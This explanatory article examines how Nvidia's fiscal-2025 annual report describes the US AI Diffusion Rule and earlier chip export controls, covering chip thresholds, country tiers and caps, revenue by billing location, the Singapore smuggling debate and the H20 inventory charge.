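# Nvidia's fiscal-2025 annual report: the AI Diffusion Rule, export controls and stakes in private companies

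## What the annual report is, and what the AI Diffusion Rule required

Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. US law requires it, like other companies with shares on American exchanges, to file an audited annual report, called the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025) covers fiscal 2025, which ran from 29 January 2024 to 26 January 2025, and the company signed it on 26 February 2025. In a press release that day, Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $130.5 billion for the year, up 114%. Revenue in the last quarter was $39.3 billion, of which $35.6 billion came from data-centre products. Most of the chips that US export rules restrict are data-centre products, so investors had good reason to read the report's passages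 on exports closely.

Nvidia describes the export rules in Item 1 of the report, under the heading "Government Regulations", and returns to them in Item 1A, the risk factors. Item 7 is management's discussion of the year's results. The underlying figures are in the notes to the accounts, with shares in private companies in Note 8 and revenue by country in Note 16. An outside auditor vouches for the accounts and their notes, including the dollar figures in Note 8, but not for the risk factors, which include statements about how regulation might affect sales.

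### What risk factors are for

The SEC tells companies, in Item 105 of its Regulation S-K, to discuss the material factors (roughly, those important to a reasonable investor) that make investing in their shares speculative or risky. If the discussion runs past fifteen pages, the company must open it with a bulleted summary of no more than two pages. Nvidia's discussion runs from page 13 to page 32, and its summary includes "restrictions on the export of our products, which may adversely impact our business".

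Companies also write risk factors to protect themselves. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders generally cannot win damages over a prediction that turned out wrong if the company identified it as forward-looking and included "meaningful cautionary statements" with it. Boilerplate does not qualify; the company has to name the important risks specific to it. A notice before Item 1 of Nvidia's report lists words that identify forward-looking statements ("may", "will", "expect" and eleven others) and refers readers to the risk factors. Leaving out a likely risk may harm a company much more than including a remote one, so its lawyers have reason to include both.

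The Act protects predictions, but not misstatements about what has already happened. A company that warns that something could happen when it knows it already has may mislead investors about the present. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, let a suit against Facebook go ahead on this ground in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, and shareholders said it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the case.

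In the legal notes to its accounts, Nvidia describes a dispute over what it had told investors. In 2017 and 2018 people were buying its gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by performing calculations. When coin prices fell, so did this demand. Shareholders sued in December 2018, alleging that Nvidia and its executives had played down how much of the company's growth came from miners, and so had hidden a risk already present in its sales. A trial court dismissed the case in 2021, and the Ninth Circuit revived part of it in 2023. The Supreme Court heard Nvidia's appeal in November 2024, but on 11 December dismissed it as "improvidently granted", meaning that the justices should not have taken it up. The appeal concerned how much evidence shareholders must produce at the outset of a suit, so even a ruling would not have settled when a warning becomes misleading. The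 case returned to the trial court, and no court had decided whether Nvidia's statements were false. Separately, Nvidia had paid $5.5 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges that two of its quarterly reports left out the effect of mining on gaming revenue, without admitting or denying the charges.

The 2025 report is carefully worded as a result. Nvidia writes that product defects "have caused and could cause" significant expense, and that misjudged demand "has led and could lead" to mismatches with supply. On export controls, it writes that its competitive position "has been harmed" and may be harmed further. Only the statements with "has" or "have" report facts. Those with "may" give no probability and usually no amount. They show what Nvidia was willing to warn of on the day it signed the report, but they aren't forecasts.

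### A licence for every destination

Nvidia calls the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) the "AI Diffusion IFR". The Bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. An IFR, or interim final rule, is a regulation that an agency issues with legal force before it has considered public comments. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to study it and comment on it before they had to comply.

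When Nvidia wrote the report at the end of February, the rule was already law, but exporters did not yet have to obey it. They never had to, because BIS announced in May that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

Controls from 2022 and 2023 already covered China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. BIS extended the requirement to chips made abroad with American technology, which matters for Nvidia because TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan. The rule also required a licence to export the model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models, but only for unpublished models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or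 more operations.

### Which chips the rule covered

The controlled chips are those in category 3A090.a of the export-control list, and 4A090.a covers the computers and boards that contain them. BIS had split 3A090 into an upper band (.a) and a lower band (.b) in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Two quantities decide where a chip falls:

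- Total processing performance (TPP) = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation
- Performance density = TPP ÷ relevant chip area in square millimetres

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A modern AI chip typically does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score either way. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's restatement of the test, a chip belongs in 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 *and* its performance density is at least 5.92.

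Nvidia's data sheets often give speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the stated speed. The control measure uses the speed without sparsity, so anyone applying the test has to halve those figures. The table does this for three Nvidia chips, using the fastest version of the H100.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Category |
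|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 242.5 | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| L40 | 362 | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |

The H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, has more than three times the TPP needed to qualify, so its density makes no difference. The L4, a small card for running trained models, has about an eighth of the H100's TPP. That is far below 4,800 but above the lower threshold of 1,600, and the L4's chip is small enough that its performance density puts it in the top category. BIS had added the density test in 2023 to stop buyers from getting around the limit on big chips by wiring together many small, efficient ones.

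The results can be odd. For example, the L40 is 50% faster than the L4, but its chip is twice the size, so it falls in the lower band, for which BIS did not require a worldwide licence.

This explains which eleven products Nvidia's report lists as affected. Three are cards of the same generation: the L4, the L40S and the RTX 6000 Ada. The other eight are the GB200, B200 and B100, the H200, H800 and H100, and the older A800 and A100. The list ranges from the L4 up to the GB200, which combines two of Nvidia's newest data-centre processors with a general-purpose one, but omits the L40. The A100, a chip from 2020, narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of 4,992. Nvidia adds that the requirement would also apply to future products that meet the same thresholds and to any system that contains a covered chip.

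### Three groups of countries

How the licence requirement applied depended on the buyer's country and on where the buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany counted as Chinese.

The most favoured group, which lawyers and journalists call Tier 1, consists of the United States and eighteen allies. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company from one of these countries needed no licence to keep buying chips for use within the group. It had to certify once that it would not pass the chips on to companies outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

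Tier 3 consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing presumption that it would refuse licences for this group.

Every other country is in Tier 2, where the rule made the biggest changes. These countries include India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Switzerland and several members of the European Union and NATO, such as Poland and Portugal. BIS set a cap of 790 million TPP for each country for 2025 to 2027. It would presume to approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates the cap to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia sells). That works out at 15,800 TPP per GPU, almost exactly the H100's score.

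The cap was the same for India and Iceland, and it was a total for the three years. The operative wording, in the policy archive AGORA's copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), counts cumulatively from 2025, although BIS's explanatory text refers at one point to adding up the licences of "a given calendar year". A government could double its cap by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. In AGORA's copy, the list of countries that had done so is empty.

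### Ways around the cap

BIS allowed any customer outside Tier 3 to receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if it bought directly from the exporter and certified that it was within the limit. AGORA's text defines the customer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. These orders did not count towards a country's cap, which covered only licensed chips.

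Large buyers could apply to become validated end users, which are data-centre operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves in advance. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that their chips also did not count against the country's cap. BIS gave this approval in two forms.

Universal status (UVEU) was for companies with headquarters in Tier 1, such as the big American cloud providers. A single approval let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, but they could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's entire cap for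 buyers without the status.

National status (NVEU) was open to companies from Tier 2 as well, one country at a time. Each approved company got its own ceiling in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. Those ceilings equal 40,000 and 320,000 H100s, round numbers that officials probably started from. By 2027 one approved company could hold more than six times as much computing power in a country as the country's cap allowed all other buyers combined. BIS intended this contrast because, it wrote, the caps would encourage operators to qualify.

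Qualifying was demanding. Under the conditions in AGORA's copy, an operator had to:

- meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud security, with an outside assessor attesting to it every year;
- build server rooms without windows, and have either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response time;
- remove advanced chips and networking equipment by Chinese and other Tier 3 makers from its supply chain;
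- account to BIS twice a year for its controlled chips, site by site;
- refrain from training the most advanced models outside Tier 1 without permission.

Applicants for national status also had to name their customers, with few exceptions, and explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country (BIS suggested timing signals to nearby servers). They also needed their own government to have an arrangement with the US government. BIS gave operators until January 2026 to meet the main physical, cyber and personnel security standards.

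### The government's reasons

BIS justified the rule by citing intelligence and homeland-security assessments that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and strengthen foreign militaries. Training an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips working together for months, so limiting large clusters of chips would limit who could build one. Earlier controls had instead tried to keep even small numbers of chips from the armed forces of particular countries. BIS also said that Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary, and that a worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where the chips were going.

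The Bureau of Industry and Security also accepted that a blanket restriction would do harm. It wrote that foreign companies could not get the full benefit of AI without large numbers of chips, and that American developers might need to build abroad to keep their lead. It tried to strike a balance through caps and exceptions, and it put no new limits on customers who only use an American model over the internet.

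How well the rule struck its balance depends a good deal on BIS's forecast of the computing power that the most advanced models would need. BIS set the ceilings for national validated end users so that their clusters would stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind that forecast. It attributes the numbers to "an extensive analysis" but does not show the calculation alongside them. If the frontier moved faster than BIS expected, approved companies would fall further behind than it intended. If developers learned to train comparable models with fewer chips, the ceilings would be less restrictive than it hoped. BIS expected trade in advanced chips to continue "largely unimpeded", but Nvidia did not share that view.

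## What Nvidia said the AI Diffusion Rule would do

In its risk factors, Nvidia lists six ways the rule might damage its "long-term financial results and competitive position". Nvidia's market would shrink, a few approved cloud companies would gain an advantage, and customers would look for suppliers outside American control. Compliance costs would rise, other governments might retaliate, and Nvidia might have trouble developing products and supplying customers. The company doesn't rank these harms or estimate how much revenue it would lose from any of them.

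Nvidia writes that the rule "will, unless modified," require licences worldwide, because BIS had already made it law, but uses "would" for most of the harmful effects. It presents the effects of older controls as having already happened. For example, it says they have encouraged foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors, though it doesn't say which governments or how many orders it lost.

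In its passages on exports in Items 1 and 1A, Nvidia describes the rule's tiers and the two kinds of approved data-centre operator, but does not give the size of the country caps or the allowance for small orders. It warns that controls could "prohibit" exports to any or all customers in markets including China and "over 150 countries" in Tier 2, although the rule capped exports to Tier 2 countries and did not ban them. The count roughly matches the "about 150" in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). An investor could learn from the filing that most of the world faced restrictions, but not whether the limits were low enough to reduce Nvidia's sales.

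### A smaller market

Nvidia correctly writes that the restrictions would apply even to "products sold years ago". The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export a covered chip, re-export it or transfer it within a country, whatever its age. A Brazilian company selling used A100s to another Brazilian company would have needed a licence even for a small order, because the small-order allowance did not cover transfers within a country. But the seller could have kept using the chips without a licence, and chips exported before 2025 did not count towards Brazil's cap.

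*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a February 2025 analysis by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, values each country's cap at about $1.25 billion. Most of the 150 countries would probably never have bought that much by 2027, so the effect on Nvidia's sales of new chips depended on the few that would. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023. Developers planned to increase that to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. By comparison, 50,000 H100s, with their servers and cooling, need only about 75 megawatts. India had about 3 gigawatts planned, but more of its capacity was tied to American cloud companies, which could get approval to exceed the cap.

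The caps would also have allowed fewer chips over time, because BIS fixed them in computing power. By CSIS's conversion, a country could have bought 50,000 H100s, but only about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 of the later GB300s. Newer chips cost more each but usually deliver more computing power per dollar, so the amount a country could spend under the cap would probably have fallen too.

Some of the changes would have helped Nvidia. CSIS points out that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and that the rule would have let them place small orders without one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, thought that parts of the rule looked more dramatic than they were, since most of the world's AI computing capacity was already in the United States. Harithas likewise puts over half of that capacity in the United States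 and over three quarters in Tier 1 as a whole, but he objects that this "grossly understates" the damage to countries such as Malaysia, whose plans depended on buying more chips.

The AI developer Anthropic defended the caps differently in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to the Commerce Department in April. It argued that chips and power equipment were too scarce to build AI data centres on a large scale both in the United States and abroad. If so, a chip that Nvidia could not send to Malaysia would have gone to a buyer in Texas or Australia, and the caps would have moved sales without reducing them. This is a good reply while Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, but Nvidia's warning concerns the long term, when supply may catch up with demand.

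### Approved companies and foreign rivals

Nvidia also expected the rule to steer business towards cloud companies with universal status (UVEU), which "may choose to favor their own accelerators". It doesn't name any, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design AI chips, and all could have applied. The rule's thresholds and limits covered their chips as well as Nvidia's, so the companies would have gained mainly as buyers. In Harithas's example, a Malaysian operator that has borrowed heavily to build a data centre can't afford to leave it empty while it waits for national approval, so it will probably lease the space to an American cloud company that already has universal status. The cloud company can then decide whose chips to install.

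This is plausible, but Nvidia's phrase "a select number of government-approved firms" suggests a quota, and BIS did not set one. It planned to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, as appropriate. Microsoft and Oracle, two of the likely beneficiaries, had lobbied against the rule along with Nvidia, according to Fortune (2025). Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably put the company over the 7% limit for a single country.

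The harm Nvidia lists may have been close to the rule's purpose. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Heim (2025) describes computing power as the framework's leverage over the spread of AI. He includes the leading position of Tier 1 computing providers among the framework's strategic implications.

The two sides' arguments about foreign competition mostly concerned different periods. Nvidia expected customers to invest in products that American rules did not affect. Brookings agreed, predicting that the rule would lower demand for American-designed chips and encourage countries to build computing systems without them.

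Anthropic answered that the Chinese alternatives weren't good enough. By its figures, Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only about a fifth of the earlier 910B chips were made without defects. CSIS cites a forecast that China would make a combined 1.8 million of these two chips by the end of 2025, while American labs and cloud companies would deploy 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States. China would probably keep most of the chips it made.

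Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs scarce chips, so it had an interest in the outcome. CSIS was quite critical of the rule but reached a similar view of Huawei, though Anthropic and CSIS both rely partly on the research firm SemiAnalysis. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that the rule's limits on Chinese equipment also gave operators that wanted validated status a reason to avoid Chinese suppliers.

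None of this shows that customers would have stayed with Nvidia for ten years. Harithas expected Tier 2 governments to accept the rule in public, use up their caps and start work on modest alternatives, such as chips designed for a narrow range of industrial tasks. He also thought they might turn to openly published AI models. The rule did not control these models, and China was becoming their leading supplier.

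The importance of these long-run losses depends on when one expects the most powerful AI to arrive. Anthropic expected it by 2027, so it cared most about the next two or three years. Harithas allowed that a government with such a forecast might accept alienating Tier 2, but he thought the rule might be self-defeating if its aim was lasting American control.

### Costs, retaliation and disruption

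The compliance burden is the easiest of the six harms to confirm, because BIS wrote it into the rule. Under the small-order allowance, an exporter had to send BIS a copy of the customer's certificate within 30 days of shipping and notify BIS before any shipment totalling 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. A company with universal status had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a data centre in a new location. The paperwork was lighter inside Tier 1, where exporters had to file a customer's certificate with BIS only if that customer was receiving the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s.

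Nvidia doesn't estimate what this would cost. In the same risk factors, it complains that existing licences for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam took a long time and came with onerous conditions "even for small-sized systems". If CSIS is right about who could use the small-order allowance, it would have solved part of that problem.

It is unclear from the rule's text whether other governments would have retaliated. Nvidia reports that Chinese regulators were investigating whether its compliance with American export controls discriminated unfairly against customers in China, but the investigation concerned controls already in force, and the new rule changed little for China. It changed much more for friendly Tier 2 countries such as Poland and India. Harithas expected bitterness and a slow drift away from American technology there, and considered open rebellion a lesser danger.

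Nvidia also said that licensing could delay its product development, interfere with support for existing customers and force it to move operations out of some countries. It had already moved some testing, validation and distribution work out of China and Hong Kong after the 2022 controls.

BIS had anticipated much of this. It wrote an exception that let private companies outside Tier 3 receive controlled chips without a licence to develop, produce or store them, if the final customers were also outside Tier 3. Nvidia's engineers in Israel, a Tier 2 country where it has a large development centre, could therefore have kept working with the chips. Companies controlled by a foreign government could not use the exception, and exporters had to count the chips at each site. An older exception for servicing and replacement parts also remained. Nvidia mentions neither exception when it describes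 this harm, which is probably the weakest of the six.

### Nvidia's public campaign

Six weeks before Nvidia signed the annual report, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, attacked the rule on the company's blog, calling it "misguided" and a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Fortune (2025) described the post as "unusually blunt". Writing a week before Donald Trump began his second term, Finkle praised the first Trump administration's record on AI and looked forward to a return to policies that would strengthen American leadership.

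Finkle wrote in the statement that the rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests", even though nobody had to comply for another 120 days. The annual report, where a misleading statement could bring a lawsuit, describes harms that would or could happen. It is mainly about damage to Nvidia's competitiveness, while Finkle wrote about damage to America's.

He also claimed that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". This was misleading, because under another BIS exception companies could send chips to any country outside Tier 3 without a licence if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's list of affected products in the annual report includes no gaming cards, although its list for the 2023 controls includes one, the RTX 4090.

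Finkle said the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". Export Compliance Daily reported that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to keep the technology from foreign adversaries while sharing its benefits widely with partner countries. Anthropic, like BIS, argued that a worldwide licence requirement would make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through third countries.

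Anthropic's examples are of mixed value. One is a prosecution in Singapore over an alleged $390 million scheme involving servers with Nvidia chips. Singapore was in Tier 2, so the rule would have limited sales there. Another is a South Korean company that sent 53,000 chips worth $12 million to China. Those chips cost about $230 each, far too little for the data-centre chips at issue, and South Korea was in Tier 1, where the caps did not apply. Anthropic also thought the small-order allowance could help smugglers. It said a customer could order roughly $40 million of chips without review, and asked the government to lower the limit.

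### Withdrawal in May 2025

In February, Harithas judged that the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace the rule and expand it. On 8 May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for a revised system of tiers, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland and more effort against smuggling to China. BIS instead announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the rule, two days before exporters had to comply and before the public comment period had ended. The rule's official record, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), lists 67 comments.

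The announcement stopped enforcement but did not repeal the rule, which had formally been in effect since 13 January. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS said it would publish a Federal Register notice to repeal the rule and would issue a replacement later. Nvidia no longer had to prepare for the caps, but it now faced a replacement with undisclosed terms.

The administration later took a quite different approach to chip exports. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) describes a January 2026 rule that permits sales of some advanced chips to China, alongside a tariff that works as a 25% fee on them. The rule opens one Tier 3 market on particular terms and does not recreate a worldwide system of tiers and caps.

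No exporter ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody can test Nvidia's claims about a smaller market, favoured cloud companies or foreign rivals against actual sales. Sales in the months before the deadline are also a poor guide. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling before the deadline, so the prospect of the rule may have temporarily raised demand for Nvidia's chips. Other governments could have retaliated as soon as BIS published the rule, but they had only four months to do so and could see that the new administration might change it. Readers can check the claims about compliance and disruption against the rule's text, but the text doesn't show how quickly BIS would have handled applications or how strictly it would have enforced the conditions.

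## The controls already in force, and the loss that followed

The older U.S. export controls on China had already applied to Nvidia for two and a half years when it signed its fiscal 2025 report. Six weeks later, the U.S. government extended them to the main AI chip Nvidia could still sell there, and the company lost billions of dollars.

### Five years of warnings

In its report for fiscal 2022, filed in March 2022, Nvidia warned of export controls only in general terms. That August the US government told the company that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. In October BIS published a broader rule, covering any chip that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that needed no licence because their slower connections kept them below the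 second threshold.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with measures of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which covered the A800 and H800. The rule also covered the L4, L40, L40S and a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and applied to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as well as China. Six days after announcing the rule, the government cancelled the grace period for five of Nvidia's chips.

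| Annual report | Filed | Rules and chips it adds | Wording on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | March 2022 | None by name | Harm is possible |
| Fiscal 2023 | February 2023 | 2022 controls: A100, H100 | Harm is possible |
| Fiscal 2024 | February 2024 | 2023 controls: A800, H800, L4, L40, L40S, RTX 4090 | Position "has been harmed" |
| Fiscal 2025 | February 2025 | Blackwell chips (B200, GB200); AI Diffusion Rule | "has been harmed", "may be further harmed" |
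| Fiscal 2026 | February 2026 | April 2025 licence requirement for the H20; H200 licence | "will be further harmed", "effectively foreclosed" |

Nvidia began describing the harm as a fact in its fiscal 2024 report, the first after BIS closed off the A800 and H800. In fiscal 2025 it wrote that its position might suffer further if the government changed the controls again. The next big change came in the fiscal 2026 report, where Nvidia (2026) wrote that its position would suffer further if the existing restrictions stayed in place.

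In its next annual report, Nvidia also stated as fact several smaller risks that it had described only as possible in fiscal 2025. It reported that lower demand because of export controls had left it with excess inventory, and that the Chinese government had steered customers to local competitors.

### Licences that did not come

By February 2025 Nvidia had received no licences to ship its restricted chips to China, and it understood that its partners and customers had received none either. In 2023 BIS had also created a lighter procedure, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for less powerful data-centre chips, such as the L40, and for powerful chips not designed for data centres, such as the RTX 4090. An exporter notified BIS and waited 25 days to learn whether it could ship without a licence. Nvidia reports that this process had produced no approvals for customers in China.

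Nvidia doesn't give the number of applications or notices behind these statements, so readers can't tell how often BIS refused and how often it didn't answer. The company complains that BIS decides in a closed process with no clear standards and no opportunity for review. Outside China, the government granted licences, though on terms Nvidia disliked.

Nvidia also warned that the US government might require it to build tracking and throttling into its chips, so that a chip would slow down or stop working if it detected an unauthorised location, use or system configuration. No law required this when Nvidia signed the report, but Beijing's reaction to the idea hurt Nvidia's sales later in 2025.

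### What the revenue figures show

Nvidia breaks down its revenue in Note 16 by customer billing location, the country to which it sends the invoice. Sales billed to China and Hong Kong nearly tripled in two years, from $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023 to $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025. Their share of total revenue fell from 21% to 13% because total revenue grew almost fivefold.

Both trends are compatible with Nvidia's claim of harm. Its Chinese business grew despite the controls because it kept designing chips it could legally sell there, and the figures also include gaming cards and networking equipment. If China had kept its 21% share, Nvidia would have billed about $11 billion more there in fiscal 2025. That is a poor estimate of the loss, because American cloud companies were increasing their spending unusually fast, which would have reduced China's share anyway, and Nvidia could sell elsewhere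 many of the chips it couldn't send to China.

Nvidia billed $23.7 billion in Singapore in fiscal 2025, or 18% of its revenue, up from $2.3 billion two years earlier. It explains in a footnote that customers use Singapore "to centralize invoicing" and that it almost always ships the products elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, so at least $21 billion of the goods billed there went to other countries, which Nvidia doesn't name.

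These figures became part of a debate about smuggling. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and US officials looked into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore. Some readers of the figures suspected that Singapore was a transit point, because it is a small country and its purchases had grown tenfold while controls tightened. Singapore's government replied in February that physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

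The footnote contradicts the simplest version of the accusation, that Singapore was importing $24 billion of chips and passing them on, but it can't rule out smuggling. Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and distributors, and its shipping records don't show what later buyers do with the servers. Singapore brought a fraud case the day after Nvidia signed the report, and ministers said the local companies involved had bought servers from American suppliers and sent them on to Malaysia. A smuggler could do the same with chips that Nvidia had billed to Taiwan or the United States.

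Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which it believes gives a better picture. It also recalculated the figures for the two previous years.

| Fiscal year | Billed to China and Hong Kong | Share of revenue | Customers with headquarters there | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% | not given | not given |
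| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | not given | not given | $19.7 billion | 9% |

The new figures show that China's share hardly fell in fiscal 2025 and that Chinese customers bought at least $7.9 billion of products that Nvidia had billed to other places. An investor who relied on the original note would have underestimated how much Nvidia depended on Chinese companies just before it lost much of that business.

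Singapore no longer has its own line. The United States figure rose by $16.2 billion in the recalculation, more than any other country's. This fits Nvidia's explanation that multinational customers were using Singapore for invoices. But the change moved sales between all the countries at once, so nobody outside Nvidia can work out how much of the Singapore total belonged to Chinese companies.

The location of a customer's headquarters doesn't show where the chips are running either. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, sells PCs and servers around the world, so some of the $25.0 billion may have ended up outside China. Similarly, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

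### The H20 and the unsaleable inventory

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule, and it falls below the lower band of controlled chips, 3A090.b. A chip enters that band if it has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its chip is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. It narrowly misses both tests, so Nvidia could ship it to China without a licence or a notice to BIS.

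The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's computing power, but its memory can deliver about 4 terabytes of data per second, against 3.35 for the H100, and its connections to other chips are just as fast. A chip running a trained language model often spends much of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory, so the H20 was much better at this work than one would expect from its TPP.

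Nvidia does not name the H20 in the fiscal 2025 report's passages on export controls. It mentions only new data-centre products "for which the [US government] does not require a license or advance notice". Nvidia was right to leave the H20 off its list of restricted chips, since the chip was not yet restricted. But the leaders of the House committee on China had publicly urged the White House in January to consider controls on it, so the risk was more specific than Nvidia's wording suggested.

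Nvidia warned that if the rules changed, "we may be unable to sell our inventory of such products" and that it might be unable to develop replacements, which would shut it out of all or part of the Chinese market. This warning was accurate, but Nvidia had written almost the same sentence a year earlier, and nothing of the kind followed that time.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement in effect brought back the test for interconnect bandwidth that BIS dropped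 in 2023 and added one for memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could no longer escape the controls just by lowering a chip's computing power.

Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. For the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion.

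The $4.5 billion is a cost and the $2.5 billion is revenue that Nvidia did not receive, so adding them would overstate the loss. When a company can't expect to sell its inventory for what it paid, it has to record the difference as a loss, along with losses on orders it can't cancel. Nvidia orders some components more than a year ahead, and it had built the H20 for a single market.

The charge was larger than the $3.7 billion that Nvidia had set aside for all excess inventory in fiscal 2025. Gross profit was 60.5% of revenue in the quarter, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025). Without the charge, it would have been about 71%. Revenue still rose 69% from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion.

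Nvidia recovered a little of the loss in the following quarter by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. But it estimated that the controls would cost it about $8 billion in H20 sales that quarter.

An investor reading the annual report in February could have known that this type of loss was possible, but not how large it might be. The report gives no sales or inventory figures for the H20, which brought in about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter of the ban. The best available clue would have been the total for China, but that was too low because it was based on billing location.

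### Pressure from Beijing

Nvidia had warned about the Chinese government as well as the American one. Chinese regulators approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The discrimination inquiry that Nvidia disclosed in its fiscal 2025 report was about whether it had met this condition.

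In September 2025 the Chinese regulators published a preliminary finding against Nvidia. By Nvidia's account, they objected that the American export controls had led it to offer "degraded products" in China, and concluded that it had broken the terms of the Mellanox approval. Nvidia could hardly have satisfied both governments, since American law forbade it to sell its best chips in China. It still faced possible fines and restrictions on its networking business when it filed its fiscal 2026 report.

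The American rules also conflicted with Chinese energy standards. In February 2025, Nvidia told investors that a Chinese agency had endorsed standards for the computing performance of data-centre chips per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. Nvidia had cut the H20's computing power to comply with the American rules but left its memory fast, which made the chip perform worse on measures of this kind. Nvidia warned that strict enforcement could keep it from designing a chip that qualified.

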